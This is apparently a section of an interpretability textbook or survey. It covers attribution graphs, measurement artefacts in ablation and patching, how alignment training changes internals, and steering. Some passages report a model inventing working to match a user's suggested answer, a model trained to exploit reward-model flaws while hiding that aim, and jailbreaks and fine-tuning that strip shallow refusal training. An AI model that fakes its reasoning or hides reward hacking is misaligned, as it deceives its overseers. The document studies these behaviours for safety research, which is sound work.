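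Pruning has to count indirect influence too. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute values of the edges and scale them so that those entering each node add up to 1. If $\tilde{A}$ is the resulting matrix, the influence along paths of every length is

$$\tilde{A} + \tilde{A}^2 + \tilde{A}^3 + \cdots = (I - \tilde{A})^{-1} - I.$$

Information in a forward pass never flows backwards, so the graph has no loops and the sum has finitely many terms. Pruning typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and lowers the explained share of behaviour by 20%. Researchers then group similar features by hand.

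In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using 30 million features. For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph had one path from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin" and another directly from "Dallas" to "Austin". When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features, the model answered "Sacramento".

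### Planning ahead

Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku represented possible rhyme words before it began a line, though they had expected it to choose one only at the end. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. They also helped to produce the word "like", which leads into "a starving rabbit".

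Suppressing the "rabbit" features made the model write a line ending in "habit" instead. In a random sample of 25 poems, adding features for "rabbit" or "green" made the model end the line with that word 70% of the time. This is strong causal evidence for planning in those poems, but the team found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Planning matters for safety because a model could work towards an outcome it has not mentioned.

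Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, looked for the same ability in open Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They count a model as planning only if it internally represents a word it has not yet written, and this representation causes it both to produce the word later and to make the text before the word fit. In one test, the models completed "Someone who handles financial records is", where a model has to anticipate "accountant" to choose "an" over "a".

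The 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it, while the two smallest models always chose "a". Setting the features for the planned word to zero made "an" less likely. When a model had wrongly chosen "a", multiplying these features by five made "an" much more likely.

Rhymes gave weaker results. Changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time in the larger models, but the words leading up to it fit the new rhyme no better than the original words did. Hanna and Ameisen changed features for sounds, whereas Lindsey and colleagues changed features for whole words, so the experiments are not directly comparable. Still, planning in Haiku's poems is poor evidence that other models plan in the same way.

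### When a model's explanation does not match its method

Haiku adds 36 and 59 along parallel paths. One estimates the size of the answer and activates a feature for sums near 92. Another uses a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, so the answer must end in 5. Together the paths give 95. When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. It had learned to explain addition from text written by people, and this did not give it access to its own method.

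Interventions mostly supported this account. Suppressing the features for the final 6 changed the answer to 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9. But suppressing those for the final 9 gave 91, not the 92 expected from adding 6 to 6.

A more worrying mismatch appeared in a harder calculation, where Haiku had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and the user said they had worked out the answer by hand as 4. The model can't directly compute this cosine, which is about 0.76. It wrote 0.8 as if it had calculated it, then multiplied by 5 to get 4. In the graph, features for the user's 4 and the coming multiplication by 5 led to 0.8, so Haiku had worked backwards from the user's answer. Suppressing either set of features made 0.8 less likely, and when the team changed the suggested answer, the written working changed to match.

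On an easier problem, which required the square root of 0.64, the model did use the square root of 64, as it had written, and a wrong suggestion did not change its final answer. The method can therefore distinguish honest working from working fitted to an answer, at least when researchers already suspect which is which. The graphs do not explain why the model relied on the suggestion in the harder problem.

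Lindsey and colleagues also studied a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in the reward models that score outputs during training, and to hide this aim. A feature for these flaws was active in all 100 test prompts when they were formatted as a conversation with an assistant, but in only one without that format. One of the flaws was a preference for poems with an extra verse about the poem itself. Suppressing the related features cut the probability of such a verse from about 48% to 12%.

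### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying account for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those accounts covered only a small part of the computation. They present their cases as proof that certain mechanisms exist, without claiming that they are typical, which is a fair answer to the complaint that they picked their examples. But it also means that an auditor who finds nothing suspicious in a graph learns little, and the researchers warn that their method would very likely miss important problems.

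Error nodes account for some of the failures. In the 18-layer test model, about 61% of the influence on the output could be traced to the prompt through features. The rest began in error nodes, which have no explanation. Error nodes can dominate on unusual text, where an auditor may most need an answer. Ameisen and colleagues could not trace why Haiku refused a request for malicious software written in scrambled spelling, because almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node.

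Freezing attention hides other mechanisms. In a multiple-choice question, the graph shows that the model copied the letter B from the option it attended to, but not how it picked that option. A later method by Kamath and colleagues recovers some of this missing information by breaking attention scores into contributions from pairs of features.

Freezing attention can also reverse the result of an intervention. In one jailbreak, Haiku began to give dangerous instructions and refused only when it started a new sentence. Lindsey and colleagues switched off features that mark new sentences. With attention frozen, the model refused more directly, but when they let attention respond, the model continued with the instructions.

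Labelling and grouping the features by hand leaves room for subjective choices. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) describes how language models can do this. The results were useful, but the study covered only 15 existing graphs from one model, and the method ignores each feature's position and its connections to other features.

### Can several circuits explain the same behaviour?

Different methods can produce the same answers. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) wrote six procedures for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two look for duplicates by counting. Transformers built to follow each procedure all scored at least 96%. Looking inside a model narrows down which procedure it follows but may not identify a single one. Sun and Toneva cite 2025 work by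 Méloux and colleagues showing that one algorithm can match several circuits and one circuit can match several algorithms.

Cross-layer transcoders can also hide intermediate steps in a computation. Suppose feature A activates B in one layer, and B activates C in the next. A transcoder can leave out B and let A write C's output directly. This often reduces the training penalty, which mainly discourages active features. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a small model whose true circuit is known. The transcoder reproduced the model's behaviour but turned a multi-step computation into a sum of single steps. An auditor could then mistake step-by-step reasoning for a memorised answer.

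Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge the problem and guard against it mainly by intervening on the original model. If B really activates C, suppressing B should weaken C. Across many pairs of features, influence in the graph correlated fairly well with the measured effect of removing the earlier feature (0.72, where 1 is perfect). Predictions of an intervention's effects became much less accurate many layers later. In the case studies, the researchers usually changed whole groups of features at once and used the range of layers with the largest effect, so the results can support the broad outline of a circuit but not every edge.

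Sun and Toneva propose a way to test whether two models use the same method without first working out what that method is. They alter parts of each model that do not affect the task, then check whether each altered version's activations are more like those of its original than those of the other model. On the task with Mary and John, similarity on a scale from 0 to 1 averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family and 0.92 within the Pythia family, but only 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families. The circuit in GPT-2 small is therefore one solution to the task, and other transformers may use another.

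### Open models and larger models

Researchers outside Anthropic can now make attribution graphs of open models using tools that Anthropic released in 2025. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring models' features, reports that several groups have reproduced many of the original findings. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the method to Gemma-3-4b-it, which takes images as well as text. Human experts still have to derive the final circuit from each graph.

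Hanna and Ameisen describe their experiments on Qwen-3 as the largest study of feature circuits in open models so far. The experiments take only about a day on one high-end processor, but storing the models, transcoders and graphs takes around three terabytes. The main obstacle to studying larger open models is that few have transcoders. Hanna and Ameisen could test only the behaviour of Qwen-3's 32-billion-parameter version, because the transcoders they used covered only versions with up to 14 billion parameters.

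## How normalisation, backup components and shared heads distort measurements

Ablation and patching measure a component's role by changing the component and observing the effect. Any of three things can make the results of a reasonable experiment misleading: later blocks respond to the change, normalisation rescales the whole residual stream, and in many models several heads share the same keys and values.

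### Self-repair after an ablation

A component can contribute to a model's answer even if deleting it barely changes that answer. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested this on factual prompts with a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family. They measured each layer's direct contribution to the logit of the model's top answer, and how far that logit fell when they replaced the layer's output with its output on another prompt. For most prompts and layers, the fall was smaller than the direct contribution, although it should have been at least as large, because replacing a layer's output can also disrupt later layers.

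When McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, later layers made up for part of its lost contribution, an effect researchers call self-repair. Attention layer 20 raised the answer's logit more than before, and some feed-forward layers that normally lower the top answer's logit lowered it less. Training with dropout, which switches off random parts of a network, might lead a model to compensate in this way, but this model was trained without it.

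Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect for single heads on ordinary text, in several model families. Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the right token's logit, but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2. Then

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\mathrm{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect} = -0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3.$$

The amount varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the right token's logit rose after the ablation.

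One cause is that later neurons often cancel part of what a head writes. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the neuron's response, and the logit falls by only 0.3. A few neurons often do much of the cancelling, but they differ from prompt to prompt.

A small effect after ablation can mean that a component is redundant rather than idle. Direct attribution measures what the component contributed in the normal pass, while ablation measures what the model loses after its other components have adjusted. Rushing and Nanda think most circuit analysis is still sound despite this problem, because it only has to separate important components from unimportant ones and the differences are usually large. Conclusions about borderline components are less reliable. Rushing and Nanda also found that the "backup" name movers in GPT-2 small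 move names in ordinary text, so the label may reflect the narrow set of prompts that researchers first used.

Some of this compensation happens without any intervention. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the vectors that adjacent blocks add to the stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, the second vector partly opposed the first, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If the two vectors are equally long, the second cancels a fifth of the first. When they doubled a block's output, the next block opposed it more strongly. When they removed the output, the next block often added something similar to what was missing, especially in the earlier layers.

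A feature that a probe or sparse autoencoder finds after one block may therefore be gone after the next. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that blocks add several candidate features and the next block removes the wrong ones, but they did not test this directly. GPT-2 does not show this pattern, so findings from the many circuit studies of GPT-2 may not apply to newer models.

### When normalisation restores an effect

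Rushing and Nanda found self-repair even in the last block of Pythia models, where ablating a head lowered the logit by less than the head's direct effect. Attention and feed-forward layers run in parallel in these models, so no later head or feed-forward layer could compensate for the ablated head. Only the final normalisation could have caused the self-repair.

Let $L$ be the right token's logit, measured from the average logit, and $D$ the head's direct effect. If $S$ is the divisor before the ablation and $S'$ the divisor after it, and the replacement output contributes nothing to this logit, then

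$$\Delta\mathrm{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right) L - \frac{S}{S'}\, D.$$

If $L = 15$, $D = 0.5$ and $S/S' = 1.02$, the logit changes by $0.30 - 0.51 = -0.21$, so a 2% change in the ratio hides more than half of the head's effect. With a ratio of 1.04, the logit rises by 0.08, which makes a helpful head look harmful.

A head's output often points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the residual stream, so removing it shortens the total and tends to shrink the normalisation divisor. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it mattered most, the divisor shrank 91% of the time when the head's output was replaced with its output from other text, and every time when it was replaced with zeros. Averaged over heads in many layers, normalisation restored about 30% of the direct effect, though Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as only a rough indication. They recommend holding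 the divisor fixed during an ablation, or at least not replacing outputs with zeros.

Normalisation also makes direct logit attribution inexact. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues measured the error by removing normalisation from trained GPT-2 models (*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, 2025). They replaced each variable divisor with a fixed average, one normalisation layer at a time, and fine-tuned the model briefly after each replacement. Loss on a filtered test set rose by only 0.03 to 0.10 across all four sizes of GPT-2. But on unfiltered text, the largest model failed so badly on a few passages that its average loss rose to 130.

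In the original GPT-2 small, direct logit attribution's estimate of a head's direct effect was off by an average of 49% of the effect's true size. In the version without normalisation, the error was zero. Attribution patching, a gradient-based shortcut, was no more accurate without normalisation, although researchers had often blamed normalisation for its errors. The softmax in attention and the nonlinear step in feed-forward layers remain likely causes.

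The altered models were also overconfident. GPT-2 has a few "confidence neurons" in its last feed-forward layer, which write long vectors but affect every logit about equally. Direct attribution of the gap between two tokens' logits would score these neurons near zero, so a researcher might dismiss them. But their long vectors increase normalisation's divisor, which shrinks all the gaps between logits and makes the model less certain. Ablating the three strongest of these neurons in the medium-sized model changed the loss before Baroni and colleagues removed normalisation, but not afterwards.

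### Patching a direction that the model does not normally use

Researchers often patch a single direction instead of a whole component, copying the value along that direction from one prompt to another. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that this can change the answer as expected even if the model doesn't store the relevant information there. In GPT-2 small, the feed-forward matrix $W_{\mathrm{out}}$ maps 3,072 neurons to a stream of 768 numbers, so changes along at least 2,304 independent directions don't affect the layer's output.

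A simple example is a network with three hidden units. It turns an input $x$ into $h = (x, 0, x)$ and outputs $2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. The first unit varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second could change the output but is dormant, because it is always zero. The third carries the signal from the input to the output.

Now patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1, along the direction halfway between the first two units, $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$:

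$$(1, 0, 1) + \big[(5, 0, 5)\cdot v - (1, 0, 1)\cdot v\big]\, v = (3, 2, 1).$$

The output is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, the same as if the patch had changed the real signal. The disconnected unit differed between the two inputs, and the patch used that difference to activate the dormant unit.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small's name-tracking circuit. They searched for directions that encode which name came first, both in a feed-forward layer that the circuit barely uses and in the residual stream. A successful patch should make the model prefer the wrong name, reducing the original logit gap by more than 100%.

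| What they patched | Reduction in logit gap | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole feed-forward layer | −8% | 0% |
| Direction found in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Removing a part that should do nothing eliminates most of the effect of the direction in the feed-forward layer, but not of the direction in the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues also show that patching one direction is roughly equivalent to a rank-one weight edit. An edit like ROME's could therefore activate a dormant pathway in a layer that never stored the fact, which helps to explain why Hase and colleagues found that tracing does not predict where editing works.

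In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that the test also rejects good explanations. In the three-unit network, the third unit's direction also has a disconnected part, $(0, -0.4, 0.8)$. Patching along only the rest of that direction, $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so only 20% of the effect remains. By this test, even the unit that carries the signal would be an illusion. Wu and colleagues regard the phenomenon as an ordinary fact about how networks represent information. They also interpret the 4.2% of flipped answers as a failure to find any structure, since their own studies have reached about 85%.

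The reply shows that removing the disconnected part is not a decisive test. It is less successful at explaining why patching one direction had a large effect when patching the entire layer had none. The layer may contain two pathways that normally cancel, but Makelov and colleagues think it unlikely that nearly every such layer would contain such a pair. A successful patch along one direction shows that it can control the answer. To argue that the model normally uses that direction, researchers should also patch the whole component and check that the effect remains.

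### Attention sinks and massive activations

*Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that in one baseline model, the first token received 46.7% of all attention on average, and 83% in layer 21. The vector at that position is often very large too. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports individual activations up to 100,000 times larger than others. Someone reading attention maps or vector lengths could easily mistake the first token for the most important part of the prompt.

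Attention heads attend to the first token largely because softmax weights must add up to one. When no token is relevant to a head, its weight still has to go somewhere, and the first token is available from every position. A token that receives weight this way is called an attention sink. According to *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024), the first token's value vectors are much smaller than those of other tokens, so a head can attend to it heavily while adding very little to the head's output.

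Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how the large numbers arise:

1. The first token can attend only to itself, so each attention layer applies the same fixed matrix to its vector in every prompt. This turns the vector towards a particular direction.
2. One or two early blocks, usually through their feed-forward layers, respond to that direction by writing huge values into a few dimensions.
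3. The values stay in the residual stream until late blocks write their negatives.

The token's meaning hardly matters. In seven Llama and Qwen models, more than 98% of the tokens in the vocabulary produced these spikes when placed first. Full stops and line breaks can produce them too.

Normalisation then removes most of what distinguishes one such token from another. Suppose a vector of 4,096 numbers has one entry of 3,000 and the rest are about 1. Its root mean square is about 47, so normalisation turns the large entry into 64 and the others into about 0.02. The heads that read the vector therefore receive almost a constant. Deleting it can still do great damage because the model relies on it as a built-in bias, but researchers can learn little about the first word from that damage. They can avoid the worst misreadings by leaving sink tokens out of averages, or by scaling attention weights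 as Elhage and colleagues did.

Researchers disagree about whether the spikes cause the sinks. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) argues that sinks result from these massive activations and not from softmax. But when Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models with different forms of normalisation, the largest activation fell from 3,818 to between 92 and 520, while their measure of sinks fell only from 46% to between 42% and 45%. In another variant, which used a squashing function instead of normalisation, spikes nearly disappeared and sinks increased to 61%. In Baroni and colleagues' altered GPT-2 models, the first token's vector was no longer unusually long, yet the share of heads with a sink fell only from 55% to 45%. Spikes probably help to create sinks in standard models, but training can produce sinks without them.

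A more effective remedy is to let a head reduce its own output. Qiu and colleagues multiply the result of attention by a gate, a set of numbers between 0 and 1 computed from the current token's vector:

$$\mathrm{head}_h(x_1, \dots, x_i) = \Big(\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_V \odot \sigma(x_i W_g)\Big) W_O,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. A head with nothing to contribute can now close its gate. The first token's average share of attention fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, and the models predicted text slightly better. Gates that did not depend on the current context left strong sinks in Sun, Canziani and colleagues' experiments. Kim, Shin and Park (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, report that Qwen3-Next uses this design, and that the gate weakens sink-related patterns more than others instead of shrinking everything equally.

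Gated models have cleaner attention maps, but the maps still need careful interpretation. A head may attend strongly to "France" but pass on almost nothing because its gate is closed. The gate also makes what the head writes depend on the querying token, so its output-value circuit is no longer one fixed matrix.

### Shared heads and the number of ablations

Circuits might be easier to study in some designs than in others. *Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) compares three Pythia models with three Qwen2.5 models. Every head in the Pythia models has its own keys and values, while the Qwen2.5 models use grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set. Venkatesh removed heads one by one, starting with the most important, and counted how many had to be removed before performance fell by 80%.

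| Model | Query heads per shared set | Name tracking | Induction | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 1 | 5 | No measurable circuit | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1 | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1 | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 7 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The recall figures are for facts that all three models in a family can recall. (For the smallest Qwen model, the paper's text gives eight ablations instead of one.) Venkatesh concludes that grouped-query attention concentrates circuits in one or two heads, which would make many large deployed models easier to analyse and monitor than researchers assume.

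But one ablation removes more from a Qwen model than from a Pythia model. Venkatesh notes that ablating a shared head disrupts every query head that uses it. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, that is half of a layer's attention, compared with a sixteenth in Pythia-1.4B. Six such ablations can disrupt up to 36 query heads, more than the 22 it took to break induction in Pythia-1.4B. On name tracking, one ablation disrupts six or seven query heads in Qwen, compared with two to five in Pythia. If we count disrupted query heads instead of ablations, the advantage disappears on name tracking and, for the two larger Qwen models, on induction. The query heads that use a shared head can also attend to different positions and write through different output matrices, so one shared head is not one simple mechanism.

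The difference in factual recall is too large for sharing alone to explain. In the two larger Qwen models, however, the critical head is in layer 0, the first block, for both recall and name tracking. Every later block depends on that layer's output, so removing much of its attention may damage text processing in general. That would also explain why easy and hard facts gave the same results, which Venkatesh takes as a sign of a stable circuit. As a control, he removed a random head from a middle layer, which did no harm. But this control cannot distinguish a specialised circuit from general damage caused by ablating layer 0. Measuring how well the model predicts unrelated text after the layer 0 ablation would be a better check.

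The smallest Qwen model provides stronger evidence that name tracking is concentrated, because its most important head for the task is in the last layer. But the model starts with a logit gap of only 0.39, so a fall of 0.31 counts as 80% damage. GPT-2 small starts with a gap of about 3.5 on its version of the task.

Venkatesh concedes that the Qwen and Pythia families also differ in training data, tokenizer and training method, and that isolating the effect of grouped-query attention would require matched models trained with and without it. Until such models exist, a fairer comparison would remove single query heads in Qwen, or groups of six or seven heads in Pythia.

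## What alignment training changes inside the model, and what steering can change

A model can stop producing harmful text either because training removed the tendency or because training left it in the weights but bypassed it. The two look alike in ordinary use, but a bypassed tendency can return.

### Toxic neurons that training leaves in place

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, examined GPT-2 medium, a 24-layer model, before and after training it to avoid toxic language. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt. If $y_+$ is the preferred response and $y_-$ the rejected one, DPO minimises

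$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_+)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_-)}\right),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the original, and $\beta$ is a constant. The loss falls when the model favours $y_+$ over $y_-$ more strongly than the original did.

Lee and colleagues trained a linear probe on 561,808 labelled comments and picked the 128 neurons whose output vectors were most similar to the probe's direction, in order to find the neurons that contribute to toxic text. When decoded with the unembedding matrix, the most toxic of these vectors promoted insults and swear words. Subtracting one of these vectors from the last layer cut the model's average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305.

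DPO cut the score to 0.208, but the toxic neurons' weights barely changed. Small changes in earlier layers shifted the residual stream so these neurons activated less. Suppose $x \cdot k$ is 0.8 for a toxic neuron with input pattern $k$. If training adds to the stream an offset $\delta$ with $\delta \cdot k = -1$, the neuron's input falls to −0.2 and it almost switches off.

The offset came from many nearly inactive neurons. GPT-2's nonlinear function gives such neurons a small negative activation. If the activation is −0.1 and training moves the neuron's output vector by $-0.01u$, the neuron adds an extra $0.001u$ to the stream. A thousand of these neurons add $u$, although no single weight has moved far. When Lee and colleagues made a few of the toxic neurons easier to activate, the score rose back to 0.458.

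Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, found that lower activation of toxic neurons explains only a small part of DPO's reduction in toxicity. They set the 256 most toxic neurons in the original models to their post-DPO activations, which reproduced 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 medium, 16.5% in Mistral-7B, and about 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B.

The rest of the effect was spread across the feed-forward layers. After DPO, slightly more than half of all neurons wrote less in the toxic direction, and the others wrote more. Some of the neurons that helped had output vectors pointing away from toxicity and became more active. When Yang and colleagues patched in all the changes that reduced writing in the toxic direction, toxicity fell further than under DPO in two models and almost as far in the other two. The patch left out the neurons whose changes worked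 against the improvement, so the match with DPO is less impressive than it seems.

Both studies support the view that alignment training bypasses what a model has learned rather than removing it, at least for toxic language in small models. Lee and colleagues suspect that DPO spreads its changes so thinly because its comparison with the original model discourages large changes. If so, training without this restraint might alter a model more deeply.

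### Six training methods compared

Alignment methods also differ in how they change a model's internal representations. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (Sinha, Garg and colleagues, 2026) applied six methods to three open models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. PPO and GRPO are reinforcement learning methods that score responses the model generates. DPO, SimPO and ORPO train the model on pairs of responses, and KTO trains it on single responses labelled as desirable or undesirable.

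They fitted linear probes to each trained model's residual stream to predict which of two responses the dataset marked as better. These labels came from another AI model's ratings, not from people. The table gives the probes' accuracy at the best layer.

| Training method | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B | SmolLM3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 84.4% | 89.0% | 76.6% |
| PPO | 84.7% | 89.0% | 76.6% |
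| SimPO | 84.6% | 89.1% | 76.6% |
| DPO | 80.3% | 84.7% | 76.7% |
| ORPO | 78.6% | 85.4% | 76.9% |
| GRPO | 94.6% | 94.8% | 81.8% |
| KTO | 95.8% | 97.0% | 92.2% |

Sinha and colleagues also used crosscoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but learn one set of features for two models at once. Most features survived every method. DPO tended to rotate shared features, while ORPO weakened them. They conclude that two models whose outputs seem equally well aligned can still differ in how easily an auditor can read preferences from their activations.

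Several details of the experiment weaken the comparison between methods. The starting models were already instruction-tuned, and the further training adjusted only small add-on matrices in the attention layers. General quality scores hardly moved for most methods, so PPO and SimPO may have preserved the representations by changing little. ORPO was the exception, cutting Llama's score from 6.33 to 2.12 out of 10, but its learning rate was also ten times DPO's. Each method's probes used the version of the dataset matched to that method, which may account for some of KTO's lead. Sinha and colleagues made no interventions, so they can't tell whether the models use the preference information the probes detected.

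### Why safety training acts on the first few tokens

Because each new token depends on the ones before, training can change a whole response by changing only how it begins. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) tested whether safety training takes this shortcut. They ran aligned chat models and their unaligned base versions on harmful answers to 330 requests, and at each position $t$ measured how far the two sets of predictions differed:

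$$D_t = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{aligned}}(y \mid x, y_{<t}) \log \frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

Here $x$ is the request and $y_{<t}$ is the answer so far. For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, the difference was large over the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards. Once a harmful answer was a few tokens long, the aligned model predicted the rest much as the base model did.

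Learning only to open with a refusal works as a shortcut because base models already tend to continue a refusal once it has begun. The Llama base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but only 2.1% when its response had to begin with a short apology and refusal. Training also does little to teach a model more than the opening. People who write example responses don't start to help with a crime and then refuse halfway through. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own responses, so a model that always opens with a refusal is never scored on recovering from a bad start.

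*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) explains the same pattern through the size of the training signal. If the model gives the correct next token a probability $p$, the gradient of the loss $-\log p$ with respect to that token's logit is $p - 1$. A refusal token with $p = 0.1$ produces a gradient of size 0.9. A later token to which the base model already gives $p = 0.99$ produces a gradient of size only 0.01, so training hardly changes the model's predictions at that position.

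Lyu and colleagues prove a bound on the gradients at late tokens that shrinks with $\sqrt{2\epsilon}$ when the model gives each late token a probability above $1 - \epsilon$. In the Llama models they measured, late tokens had probabilities closer to 0.5. At 0.5 the factor is 1, so the bound no longer implies any reduction. The theorem gives a plausible reason for the direction of the effect but does not explain its size. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) adds that the effect may also arise because early tokens influence the predictions at all later positions and so collect training signal from them too.

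### Training the rest of the response

Qi and colleagues tried to extend safety training with recovery examples, which are responses that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 of these, with harmful openings of varying length up to 100 tokens, and included ordinary instructions to preserve the model's other behaviour. When a response already contained five harmful tokens, the original model gave a harmful answer 42.1% of the time and the retrained model 2.8%. With 40 tokens, the rates were 57.0% and 4.5%. General quality dropped slightly, from a 51.8% win rate against a reference model to 49.5%. Deliberately harmful fine-tuning could still undo the protection.

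For that problem they proposed the opposite approach, protecting the opening tokens while a customer fine-tunes the model. Their method multiplies the usual training signal at each position by

$$w_t = 2\,\sigma\!\left(-\beta_t \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right).$$

Suppose fine-tuning has made a token 7.4 times as probable as it was in the aligned model, so the natural logarithm of this ratio is 2. At the second to fifth tokens, where $\beta_t = 2$, the weight falls to 0.04 and learning almost stops. After the fifth token, where $\beta_t = 0.1$, the weight is still 0.90.

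Ordinary fine-tuning on a harmless dataset of chat summaries raised Llama's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 23.4%, while the constrained version raised it only to 3.2%. The constraint made the summaries only slightly worse, but it lowered accuracy on a mathematics dataset from 41.7% to 37.4%. A company can impose this constraint on customers who fine-tune through its own service, but not on someone who has downloaded the weights.

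More recent proposals act on more of the response:

- Lyu and colleagues found that harmful text can lead a model into a harmful answer even after a long refusal, so they train models to recover from any point in a response.
- *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trains in stages. Compared with standard DPO, it suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as strongly in total, and 2.7 times as strongly between positions 20 and 100.
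- *ShallowDefend* (2026) has the model write an assessment and commit to a decision before it replies. Training then mostly changes the assessment instead of a refusal phrase. Overwriting the decision made replies safer or less safe, which confirms that the decision matters but also means that the reply still depends heavily on one short passage.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) suggests that a model may have information that its response is harmful without using it to stop. The researchers inserted the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn into the middle of a harmful response. The activations at those tokens separated harmful from harmless text very clearly, and more clearly the longer the response had gone on. The activations at ordinary response tokens gave a much weaker signal.

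### Steering with a difference of averages

Developers can also change a model's behaviour while it runs, without touching its weights. The usual method, called steering, collects activations $h$ at one layer from responses that show a trait and from responses that don't, and subtracts one average from the other:

$$v = \overline{h}_{\text{with trait}} - \overline{h}_{\text{without trait}}, \qquad h \leftarrow h + \alpha v.$$

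A positive $\alpha$ strengthens the trait and a negative one weakens it. The method relies on the residual stream being a sum, since later layers read the added vector just as they read the outputs of earlier layers.

The steering vector contains every average difference between the two groups of responses. If the flattering responses in a sample are also longer and more cheerful, steering against flattery may also make the model's responses shorter and less cheerful. Because of superposition, a vector of large enough magnitude will also affect unrelated features.

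The effect of a steering vector depends on its strength and the layer where it is added. A vector added too late leaves few layers to act on it, and one added early may not match how the model represents the trait at that depth. Normalisation limits the useful strength. If the steering vector is as long as the original activation and at right angles to it, normalisation shrinks the original content to 71% of its former size. A vector three times as long leaves 32%, so the later layers receive mostly the steering vector. This is one likely reason why strong steering makes text repetitive or incoherent.

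Some behaviours respond strongly to steering. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues found that refusal in open chat models depends largely on a single direction, which implies that refusal training gives little protection against anyone who can alter a model's internals.

### Persona vectors and emergent misalignment

In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues automated the search for steering vectors. Given only a description of a trait, such as sycophancy or a tendency to make things up, another language model writes prompts that encourage or discourage it. The difference between the target model's average activations under the two sets of prompts is called a persona vector. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that developers can use persona vectors to monitor and suppress a trait, including after fine-tuning has introduced it by accident.

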